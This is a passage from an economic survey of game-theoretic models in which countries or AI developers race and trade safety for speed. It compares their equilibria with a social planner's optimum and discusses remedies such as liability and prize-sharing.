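Country B's use of AI, T_B, lowers everyone's chance of survival. It reduces A's welfare by the same percentage whatever A does, so it doesn't affect which T_A is best. A therefore runs its AI for as long as Jones's planner would, until v(c) reaches g/δ = 10, which takes 4.5 years. B does the same. Together they run AI for a combined nine years, and the risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.09), or 8.6%, though each country gets only 4.5 years of growth.

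A planner for both countries would count the deaths in both. If both run AI for another year, each country's citizens gain 10% in consumption and face a 2% risk of death, since either programme could kill them. The planner's condition becomes v(c) = g/(2δ) = 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never starts. The two programmes together amount to a single world programme with 10% growth and a 2% risk, which Jones's planner also rejects.

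The table gives each country's expected welfare, measured as the utility of a year of life times the chance of survival. Country A's figure comes first.

| | Country B does not use AI | Country B uses AI for 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Country A does not use AI | 6.00, 6.00 | 5.73, 6.08 |
| Country A uses AI for 4.5 years | 6.08, 5.73 | 5.81, 5.81 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Using AI raises a country's welfare by about 0.08, whatever the other country does, and lowers the other's by about 0.27. Both therefore use it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If only one gave up AI, the two countries' combined welfare would rise, but its own would fall from 5.81 to 5.73.

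With γ = 1, the damage is far greater. The planner would again choose not to start running AI, but each country would run it for 40 years. The joint risk of extinction would reach 55%, and each country's expected welfare would fall from 6 to 4.5.

The whole gap comes from an externality, since each government ignores the deaths that its programme might cause abroad. Neither country is racing, because there is no prize for finishing first and each would choose the same 4.5 years if the other did not exist. With these numbers, a government that gave a foreign life even two-thirds of the weight of a domestic one would have no reason to start. Bostrom remarked in the LessWrong discussion that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. If he is right, few governments would give foreign lives that much weight.

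The size of the gap depends on how dangerous the AI is:

| Risk per year of use in either country | Years of use each country chooses | Years the planner would choose for each | Welfare when countries choose | Welfare when the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26.7 | 19.9 | 6.57 | 6.60 |
| 0.5% | 11.0 | 4.5 | 5.97 | 6.08 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 0 | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

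A country acting alone starts using AI whenever δ is below g/6, or 1.67%, while the planner starts only when δ is below g/12, or 0.83%. Between those two levels, the country uses AI and the planner does not. When the danger is above 1.67%, each country refuses AI out of self-interest, so no planner is needed to stop it. When the danger is very small, the countries run AI for too long but lose little by doing so.

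The 0.5% row is perhaps the most discouraging, because both countries end up slightly worse off than if nobody had invented AI. At this level of risk, AI is safe enough that the planner would run it for 4.5 years in each country, raising welfare from 6 to 6.08. Left to themselves, the countries run it for 11 years each, and the additional danger outweighs the benefit. The planner's result alone would make the technology look worth having.

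More countries would widen the gap. Each would still start whenever δ was below 1.67%, but with five equal countries the planner would start only if δ was below 0.33%.

Häggström warns of a similar problem when developers apply a risk cutoff to one release after another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development. If companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases. The calculation shows why a cutoff meant for a single decision is unsafe when many people each apply it to their own decisions, though nobody claims that every new model carries a 2% risk.

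All these results assume that the growth from a country's AI programme benefits only that country. Suppose instead that the other country gets some of it, by buying the new medicines or copying the new methods. At a risk of 1%, the planner would start using AI once each country received at least a fifth of the growth that the other's programme produced. If the growth spilled over completely, both countries' consumption would depend on their total use, T_A + T_B. Each government and the planner would then want the same total, 4.5 years, although the countries might still argue about whose laboratories should do the work.

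The gap would also vanish if an accident could kill only the citizens of the country that caused it, since each government would then count all the deaths its own programme might cause. The assumption of a single planner therefore matters when the gains are private and the risk is shared. AI probably falls somewhere between the extremes. Cures and scientific discoveries tend to spread, whereas profits and military advantage do not. Bostrom expects that the citizens of a leading country might benefit more than others, and the people behind a successful launch most of all.

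## Race models in which developers trade safety for speed

In the example of the two countries, neither government gained from being ahead of the other. Companies and states that develop AI generally expect a reward for coming first. Race models add that reward to the planner's problem and assume that a developer can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. That assumption has some basis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, for example when extra testing delays a release and customers go elsewhere.

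In the simplest of these models, each developer chooses once how careful to be. Rivals may also compete over when to deploy a system, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the possibility that rivals slow down together without any outside authority.

### Taking fewer precautions in order to win

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams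 took.

The larger μ is, the less a team can make up for low capability by skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the least capable team possible could skip every precaution and tie with the most capable team possible taking all of them. If μ is 6, doing so makes up for only a sixth of the range in capability.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the *enmity* between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

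Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s·e, the difference between its own success and a rival's. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

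s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), or full safety if this exceeds 1.

If each team knows its own capability, c, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risks.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. Its payoff would rise by e times the leader's safety level and fall by Δ. The leader can therefore discourage the attempt only by keeping its safety at or below Δ/e, which means taking risks to stay ahead unless its margin is large.

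The table applies these rules with e = 0.5 and averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete. More enmity always raises the risk, except where the risk stays at zero. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 0% to 50%.

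Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because no team can tell that it is behind or that a rival is close. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. With μ = 6, a dangerous outcome requires every team to be weak if capabilities are private, but only requires the top two to be close in capability if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reduce the danger by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, though keeping capabilities secret could undermine the trust this requires. *Information Hazards in AI Races* examines the same trade-off for arms races.

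Armstrong and colleagues don't specify a planner, but their model implies what one would do. In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so the race changes only the risk of disaster. A planner would require full safety, which would remove that risk at no loss to the teams as a group. The gap between the equilibrium and the planner's optimum is therefore the entire risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff in this model. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.75 under the planner and 0.33 if both know only their own capability.

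The planner's problem is easier in this model than in Jones's, because nobody benefits from getting AI sooner. If precautions delayed something valuable, the planner would have to weigh the delay against the danger.

### Racing for something with negative expected value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to be first to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm has limited resources, and whatever it spends on speed, it cannot spend on reducing the probability of "doom", an existential catastrophe. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

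They also find that each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm expects to lose but races anyway. In an interview for UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so if the others are racing, it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

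More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. A small model with the same ingredients, which is an illustration and does not come from their paper, can show why. A firm that reaches AGI safely gains 1 and its rivals gain nothing, but if there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 1. The probability that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that it spends on speed. Firms discount the future at 5% a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI.

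| Number of firms | Each firm's expected gain if AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if every firm has ten times the resources | Risk that would be best for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 21% | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 23% | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | −0.08 | 26% | 27% | 8% |

The last column again assumes the original resources. The critical number is three. With four firms, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, but a firm that gave up while the others carried on would expect to lose more. Its expected loss, discounted to today, would rise from 0.05 to 0.16, because it would still face the danger from its three rivals and would have no chance of the prize.

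The effect of resources on risk changes direction because firms' impatience for AGI depends on how many firms there are. With one or two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so it wants AGI soon and spends more on speed than it otherwise would. If they had ten times the resources, AGI would come soon in any case, and they could move money into safety without waiting long. With four firms, each expects to lose from AGI, so it has a reason to delay and spends less on speed. Extra resources bring AGI closer, so each firm holds back less on speed. With three firms, none cares when AGI arrives, and resources don't affect the risk.

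The example also reproduces the increase in risk from splitting up an industry. The risk is 18% if one firm holds all the resources of the two firms in the table, 23% if the resources are divided between two firms, and 26% if they are divided among four. A planner who cared only about the firms would choose a much lower risk than two or more competing firms do. This planner ignores the public, which would share in any catastrophe and might share in the benefits.

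Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that several policies can improve welfare in some circumstances, and the critical number helps explain when. Merging firms reduces the pressure to race. Limiting computing power or other resources slows every firm down, but when there are few firms, it can also leave them with fewer resources for safety. Dziuda therefore suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, since the same support would increase the danger in a crowded industry.

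A firm may also gain by committing to a slower, safer programme if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms and offer a safer route to AGI. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind everyone relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

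### When one developer's recklessness endangers everyone

A year earlier, Polborn (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, N players each decide how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold the technology destroys everyone. If x is the loosest level that any player chooses, the probability of catastrophe is F(x).

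If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. Player i wins with probability x_i^α divided by the sum of x_j^α over all players j, where α measures how much strength counts. A player whose restrictions are 10% looser than a rival's is favored over that rival by 1.3 to 1 when α = 3 and by 17 to 1 when α = 30. The winner's payoff is π, each loser's is 0, and every player's is −1 if there is a catastrophe.

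A player with tighter restrictions than another can loosen them to match without adding danger, because the danger depends only on the loosest level. Doing so also improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium all players therefore choose the same level, even if some care far more about winning than others. The player with the highest π has the most to gain from loosening further. If that player has no reason to do so, neither does anyone else, so its preferences alone determine which levels can last. If nine players hardly cared about the prize and the tenth had a π of 0.1, they would end up at the same level as ten players with a π of 0.1.

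Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to x. The lowest risk that satisfies his condition for an equilibrium is:

risk = 1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] · [(1 + π/N)/(απ)])

For π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7% with two players and 2.6% with ten. But it rules out only gains from loosening restrictions slightly. In an equilibrium, nobody should gain from a large change either, as Polborn's general condition requires. With ten players at 2.6%, a player who doubled its x would double the risk to 5.2% but raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47%, and would gain overall. The table shows the formula's results and the lowest risks that remain after ruling out gains from changes of any size.

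| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, changes of any size | α = 30, formula | α = 30, changes of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Risk still falls as more players join, so Polborn's conclusion that two rivals are the most dangerous number holds in these cases. But when strength matters a lot, risk falls much less than his formula implies.

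These figures also describe only the best of several equilibria. If all the other players have dropped every restriction, a player gains nothing by keeping its own, so maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. As in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what the players expect each other to do. Polborn notes that they might settle on the best equilibrium because it is a natural focal point, and that it is the only equilibrium left if they move in turn. When α is large enough, though, the only equilibrium is maximal recklessness, however little the prize is worth.

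A planner would choose a completely safe level, since nobody's chance of winning changes when all players loosen restrictions together. A lone developer would do the same because it has nobody to beat. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the group gives up nothing by being safe, and all the risk comes from rivalry. With two players, α = 3 and π = 0.1, each player's expected payoff is 0.05 under the planner and −0.02 in the best equilibrium, where both would be better off if the technology did not exist.

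### Why extra rivals have opposite effects

The disagreement comes from what a developer gains and loses by being slightly less careful. When teams in the Armstrong model know nothing about capabilities, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. But a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With ten teams instead of two, each team gains as much from the cut but its expected harm is a fifth as large, so it takes more risk.

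In Polborn's model, a player that loosens restrictions more than its rivals endangers itself whether it wins or loses, so adding rivals hardly reduces the harm, but it does reduce the gain in the player's chance of winning. When two evenly matched players compete, loosening restrictions by 1% raises a player's chance of winning by 0.25α percentage points. With ten players, the increase is 0.09α percentage points, because a slight edge over nine rivals seldom decides the contest.

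The models also differ on whether an extra developer adds to the danger. Polborn's players all face the same threshold, so a newcomer who goes no further than the others adds no risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan has each laboratory choose how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more gets the laboratory to a very powerful AI sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

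If the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same regardless of the number of laboratories, laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on this research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the model's maximum, when there are four. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the prize gives laboratories less incentive to race once there are more than three, and each may do less research. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in Gan's examples, which cover one to five laboratories, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

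The assumption that suits AI depends on where the danger comes from. If all developers use similar methods and those methods become unsafe beyond a certain level of capability, they share one threshold, as in Polborn's model. If catastrophes come from individual companies' mistakes or poor security, more companies mean more chances of an accident. Both kinds of danger could exist at once.

Polborn's comparison also holds the most reckless player's π fixed as the field grows. In practice, a larger field is more likely to include someone who badly wants to win. With α = 3, going from two players to five lowers the risk from 6.7% to 4.7% if the highest π stays at 0.1, but raises it to 8.8% if one of the newcomers has a π of 0.2. Whether adding developers lowers the risk therefore also depends on how reckless the newcomers are.

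### How far racing moves the outcome from an optimum

The two countries that shared one risk went too far only because each ignored the harm it might do to the other. Gan separates this externality from the effect of the prize. His benchmark is the research share that, when applied to all laboratories, maximizes their joint profit. This excludes deaths outside the companies and benefits to customers, so it is not what a planner acting for humanity would choose.

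Under the common rule, the laboratories would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative danger by at least 0.25%, which is just enough to offset getting their profits later. A laboratory racing against two others would require a reduction of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again offset the later profits, 0.5 points are due to ignoring the harm to rivals, and the remaining 7.5 points or so are due to the fear of losing the prize.

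| Three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to a very powerful AI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a prize | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on research, so the large role of the prize partly follows from that choice. When he starts from a risk of 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the externality explains more of the gap than the prize, averaged over the two orders in which he removes them.

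His results are less encouraging than those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one cautious firm can achieve. If one laboratory adopts the common rule's research share by itself, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But when the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps even if it loses, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

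*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft of a student thesis by Currie (2026), is the only work among these that attempts a direct comparison with Jones's planner. It combines Jones's model with a two-team race based on the one by Armstrong and colleagues. The winner's use of AI determines consumption and risk for both teams, but the losing team gets only 70% of the winner's consumption. With γ = 1, growth of 10% and a risk of 1% for each unit of use, the planner would choose the familiar 40 units. The leading team would also prefer 40 units, but if it chose them, it would lose to a follower close behind.

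Currie supposes that the follower is 1.8 units of AI use behind. Overtaking the leader would spare it a 30% cut in consumption but add almost 1.8% to the risk of extinction. The follower would accept this trade until people became so rich that a year of life was worth about 20 years of consumption. The leader therefore runs its AI for 139 units to make overtaking unattractive. The chance of survival falls from 67% under the planner to 25%, and expected utility from 6.7 to 4.9, below the 6 that people would have without AI.

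Nobody knows how large the real lead is in these units. Currie chose 1.8 because it is half the 3.6 units the leader needs to stop at the planner's 40 and still win. With a lead of 3.6 or more, the race would do no harm.

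## Race models in which developers choose when to deploy

Currie's leading team used more AI than it wanted to so that a close follower would not overtake it. Developers can also get ahead by deploying a system before they have made it safe. More months of safety work lower the risk of catastrophe, but whoever deploys first may take most of the prize, leaving little for a developer still testing. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one would like because a rival may act first.

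Suppose two developers would both prefer to deploy after four years of safety work. If one expects the other to wait that long, it can deploy a day earlier, run almost the same risk and win the prize. The other can foresee this and deploy a day before that. The deployment date keeps moving earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. How early that is depends on what a developer loses by coming second.

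### A race that both sides expect to lose

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan applies this reasoning to two countries racing to build AGI. Let V be the value of AGI if it turns out safe, I the cost of deploying it, p the probability of catastrophe, and D the loss each country would suffer in one. The country that comes second gets a share S of the value. With the notation slightly changed, the payoffs are:

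First to deploy: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I

Second: (1 − p)SV − pD

Safety research reduces the risk, p, by a constant proportion per unit of time. If p started at 100% and halved every year, it would fall to 50% after one year, 10% after just over three years, and 1% after between six and seven years.

The expected loss pD appears in both payoffs, because a catastrophe hurts the country that came second as much as the one that caused it. pD therefore cancels when a country compares the two positions, and the country prefers to be first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − p)(1 − 2S)), however large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

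He expects S to be close to zero because he thinks the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically. The table sets S at zero and shows how valuable AGI has to be to pass three tests. The formulas are Tan's, and the numbers (a 10% risk and a cost of 10) are illustrative.

| Test | V must exceed | If D = 2,000 | If D = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being first is better than being second | I/(1 − p) | 11 | 11 |
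| The country that deploys expects to gain | (I + pD)/(1 − p) | 233 | 2,233 |
| The two countries together expect to gain | (I + 2pD)/(1 − p) | 456 | 4,456 |

Tan's "suicide region" lies between the first two rows. If V is 100 and D is 2,000, the country that deploys expects to lose 120 and the other expects to lose 200. Each therefore hurries to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

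The last row shows the planner's test, which adds the two countries' payoffs and so counts D twice. If V is 300, the country that deploys expects to gain 60 but the other expects to lose 200, so the planner would not deploy. Even a country that ignored the race and deployed only when it expected to gain would deploy too early, because it would not count the other country's loss. The same externality led two countries with a shared risk to overuse AI.

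Tan's planner is also too impatient. It deploys as soon as the joint payoff is above zero, so it compares deploying now only with never deploying. If V is 500, the joint payoff is 40 and this planner deploys. But if another year of research would halve the risk to 5%, the joint payoff would rise to 265, and a planner who was free to wait would do so unless the delay itself caused a large loss. The race may therefore be further from the optimum than Tan's formula implies.

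With S at zero, the suicide region has a width of pD/(1 − p), so a tenfold increase in D makes it ten times as wide. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe expands the conditions under which countries deploy at an expected loss. They don't deploy any sooner, since the first row of the table stays at 11. The region widens only because AGI has to be worth more before deploying it makes sense. Countries therefore still make deployments that would have been worthwhile with a small D but are expected losses with a large one.

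Increasing the probability of catastrophe, p, from 10% to 50% raises the first threshold from 11 to 20, because the winner is less likely to enjoy its prize.

### Whether a larger catastrophe would deter anyone

The cancellation effect depends on the payoff to a country that waits. Tan gives that country the payoff for coming second, as though the rival were sure to deploy. He defends this by saying that in a race already under way, the default is for the rival to accelerate.

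A simple example, which is not from his paper, treats the rival's decision as uncertain. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of causing ruin, the prize is 100, the loss from ruin is 2,000, deployment costs nothing and the loser gets no share of the prize. Deploying is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000, or −110, to a country. If the country waits, its rival deploys with probability q, so waiting is worth −200q. The country should deploy only if it thinks q is above 0.55.

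If the loss from ruin is 20,000, deploying is worth −1,910 and waiting is worth −2,000q, so the country deploys only if q is above 0.955. The larger loss does deter deployment, since a country that thought its rival 80% likely to deploy would deploy first in the original example but wait in this one. If the loss were below 900, the country would deploy even if it knew its rival would wait.

The size of the loss has no effect on the country's decision only when q is exactly 1. The country then faces the same 10% risk whether or not it deploys, and deploying gives it a chance at the prize. Tan's claim that the scale of the disaster cannot deter a country from deploying therefore holds only if the country is certain that its rival will deploy.

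His comparison with nuclear weapons takes the other extreme. He assumes that a country that doesn't strike keeps the peace, which amounts to setting q at zero, and finds that a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Real rivals in AI are probably somewhere between these extremes.

With a loss of 2,000, the example is a stag hunt, so mutual restraint is one of its equilibria. Tan discusses a similar result from a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. But the two sides can still slow down after a race has begun if each comes to expect the other to do the same.

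On monitoring, Tan says that if inspectors could show that a rival was years away from deploying, the leader could stop worrying about preemption and concentrate on safety. He expects the pressure to return near the end of the race, when a country that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Fudenberg and Koh find more room for restraint in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because the firms in their models can see a rival's progress and respond to it.

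The answer also depends on how dangerous the rival's system would be. The table holds the country's own risk at 10% and shows how likely the rival's deployment must be for going first to be worthwhile.

| Risk of ruin if the rival deploys | Loss of 2,000 | Loss of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | Above 0.55 | Above 0.955 |
| 15% | Above 0.37 | Above 0.64 |

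A rival might pose a 5% risk because it would do more safety work before deploying. The country's expected loss from waiting is then at most 100, compared with 110 from going first. It should wait even if it is certain to lose the race, and a larger catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting. Tan's comparison excludes this possibility because it gives both countries the same p at the same moment.

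If the rival is more dangerous and sure to deploy, a larger catastrophe instead strengthens the case for going first. The advantage of going first over waiting is 190 when the loss is 2,000 and 1,090 when it is 20,000. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right, and this belief makes the side that is more worried about catastrophe hurry most.

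Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would do little to slow the race. In his model it would raise only the estimate of D, which cancels out, and it might lead a country that trusted its own precautions more than its rival's to speed up. A warning shot is more likely to slow the race when q is below 1, because it would then raise the level of suspicion needed to justify going first. If it visibly frightened both governments, each might also become less suspicious of the other.

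### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can also make developers deploy later than they would if they cooperated. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, models two firms that can each deploy now or test their system privately and decide in the next period.

A firm that deploys a safe system earns 1 in each period it has the market to itself, while a firm that deploys an unsafe system pays a liability and withdraws the system. Deployment reveals for certain whether a system is safe, whereas a private test never flags a safe system but may miss an unsafe one. If only one firm deploys early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters. A firm that waits pays nothing if its rival's system fails, and it can learn from the failure.

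The two tables below use their formulas with numbers chosen for illustration. The liability is 1, both periods count equally, and the firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. In the first table, the systems have a 55% chance of being unsafe, tests are perfect, and a firm that deploys first keeps 80% of the market. Each cell gives Firm A's expected profit, then Firm B's.

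| | Firm B deploys now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A deploys now | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.260, 0.090 |
| Firm A waits | 0.090, 0.260 | 0.225, 0.225 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms deploy untested systems, even though a free and perfect test is available and both would earn more if they both used it.

Now suppose the chance that the systems are unsafe is 59%, a test catches only 80% of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market.

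| | Firm B deploys now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A deploys now | 0.115, 0.115 | 0.066, 0.164 |
| Firm A waits | 0.164, 0.066 | 0.099, 0.099 |

The dilemma is now reversed. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both deployed. If one firm deploys, the other learns whether its own system is safe without having to deploy it. Neither deploys, because each hopes the other will go first.

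Similarity between the systems contributes to both problems. It makes a rival's deployment more informative, which encourages firms to wait when tests are poor. It also makes being first more valuable, because a head start helps only when both systems are safe. If only one is safe, its owner gets the whole market anyway. If each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, both are safe 20% of the time when failures are independent and 45% of the time when the systems always fail together. The next table shows what the firms do at that level of risk when tests are perfect.

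| Market share kept by the first firm | Systems fail independently | Systems fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 70% | Both wait | Both wait or both deploy |
| 80% | Both wait or both deploy | Both deploy |

In the cells with two possible outcomes, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to the fear of missing out and find that these races greatly widen the range of conditions under which firms deploy too early.

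They set the liability equal to one period's profit and vary the probability that a system is unsafe. As that probability rises from just above 50%, competition first causes premature deployment and then excessive waiting. Above about 73%, no firm deploys in the first period, with or without competition. These thresholds are high only because the liability is low. If an unsafe system cost the firm 99 times what a safe one earned, an untested deployment would stop being profitable in itself at a risk of 1%.

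"Excessive waiting" here means waiting that costs the firms money. It may still benefit the public, because a firm's liability may not cover all the harm. With the numbers in the second table, society is better off with both firms waiting if the harm from an unsafe system is at least 9% larger than the total benefit of a safe one in a single period.

Tan's results differ from those of Choi and colleagues mostly because the models differ in how one developer's failure affects a rival that has waited. After a faulty product or a cyberattack that the world survives, the rival can study what went wrong, so waiting has a value that Tan's model leaves out. The model by Choi and colleagues therefore gives a reason to expect caution about survivable harms. It gives much less reason to expect caution about the catastrophe in Jones's model, human extinction, because no one would be left to learn from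 it.

### Liability and prize-sharing as remedies

The term pD cancels because it falls on both countries, so a cost that fell only on the country that deployed would not cancel. Tan proposes such a cost, a private liability for causing a catastrophe. With a liability of X, the value at which being first beats being second rises to (I + pX)/(1 − p), which equals the planner's threshold when X is 2D. In the earlier illustration, where D is 2,000, a liability of 4,000 would raise this value from 11 to 456.

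A liability of D is enough when the rival is sure to wait, because the deploying country already bears its own loss and needs to be charged only for the other's. In Tan's model, the liability must be 2D because each country expects its rival to deploy. It would then suffer the loss anyway, so its own share of the damage doesn't deter it. If the rival deploys with probability q, the liability needed is (1 + q)D.

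Less ambitious aims require a smaller liability. A liability of D is enough to eliminate the suicide region as Tan defines it, though he gives the figure as 2D. It stops a country from deploying when the prize is worth less than the country's own expected loss. If V is only 100, a liability of 800 would keep both countries from rushing.

Even so, no company or state could pay for global ruin, and after extinction nobody could collect. Tan suggests that the developer deposit money with an independent custodian and forfeit the money if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. But his equation charges the liability only if a catastrophe occurs. If a country that deployed without a certificate were sure to lose its deposit, a deposit of 400 would deter it as much as a 10% chance of losing 4,000. The deposit would then work much like a licence, and its effectiveness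 would depend on whether the certifier could recognise a safe system and had authority over both countries.

Choi and colleagues recommend making firms liable for less than the full harm an unsafe system causes. A firm receives only part of the benefit of a safe system, so full liability would make it too cautious. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is half the harm. This aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still wants to deploy before the other. They therefore also suggest weakening the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for AI models that anyone can download and run, and making systems less alike by giving academic researchers more computing power. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think governments may need to restrict early deployment directly, as with the European Union's AI Act.

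Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. A *windfall clause* is a commitment, made in advance, to hand over part of the profits from a successful AGI. This raises S, the share that goes to the country that comes second. In the same illustration, it has the following effect on the race:

| Share for the country that comes second | Value of AGI above which each country wants to be first |
|---|---|
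| 0% | 11 |
| 25% | 22 |
| 40% | 56 |
| 45% | 111 |
| 48.8% | 456 |

The winner has to give away almost half of the prize before the race slows much. The expected loss from catastrophe is still the same whichever country goes first, so the only disadvantage of going first is the cost of deployment, which is small compared with the prize. A country will accept that cost for even a modest advantage over its rival. With an equal split, each country would prefer that the other deploy first and bear the cost. Tan sees some extra delay as a useful margin of safety, because nobody can know p or D exactly.

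Prize-sharing is necessary if the winner becomes as dominant as Tan expects, but a winner that dominant could also break its promise to share. Nobody could force it to keep sharing, so the loser would have to trust it.

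## The view that rivals may restrain themselves without a planner

The two countries in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* hurry because each assumes the other will deploy. Rivals who can watch each other and change speed can instead hold back for as long as the other side does. Even rivals who care only about themselves have a reason to do this, because a catastrophe that ruined everyone would ruin them too.

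In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when profit-seeking firms would pace AI development without a government making them. *Pacing* means holding the growth of AI capability to the rate at which safety work advances. They finished the paper in September 2026, the same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to pace the frontier.

### A race against a moving threshold

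In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. Safety research and the readiness of institutions set a threshold, which rises by k units a year, where k is between 0 and 1. (Fudenberg and Koh call this speed g, the letter Jones uses for growth.)

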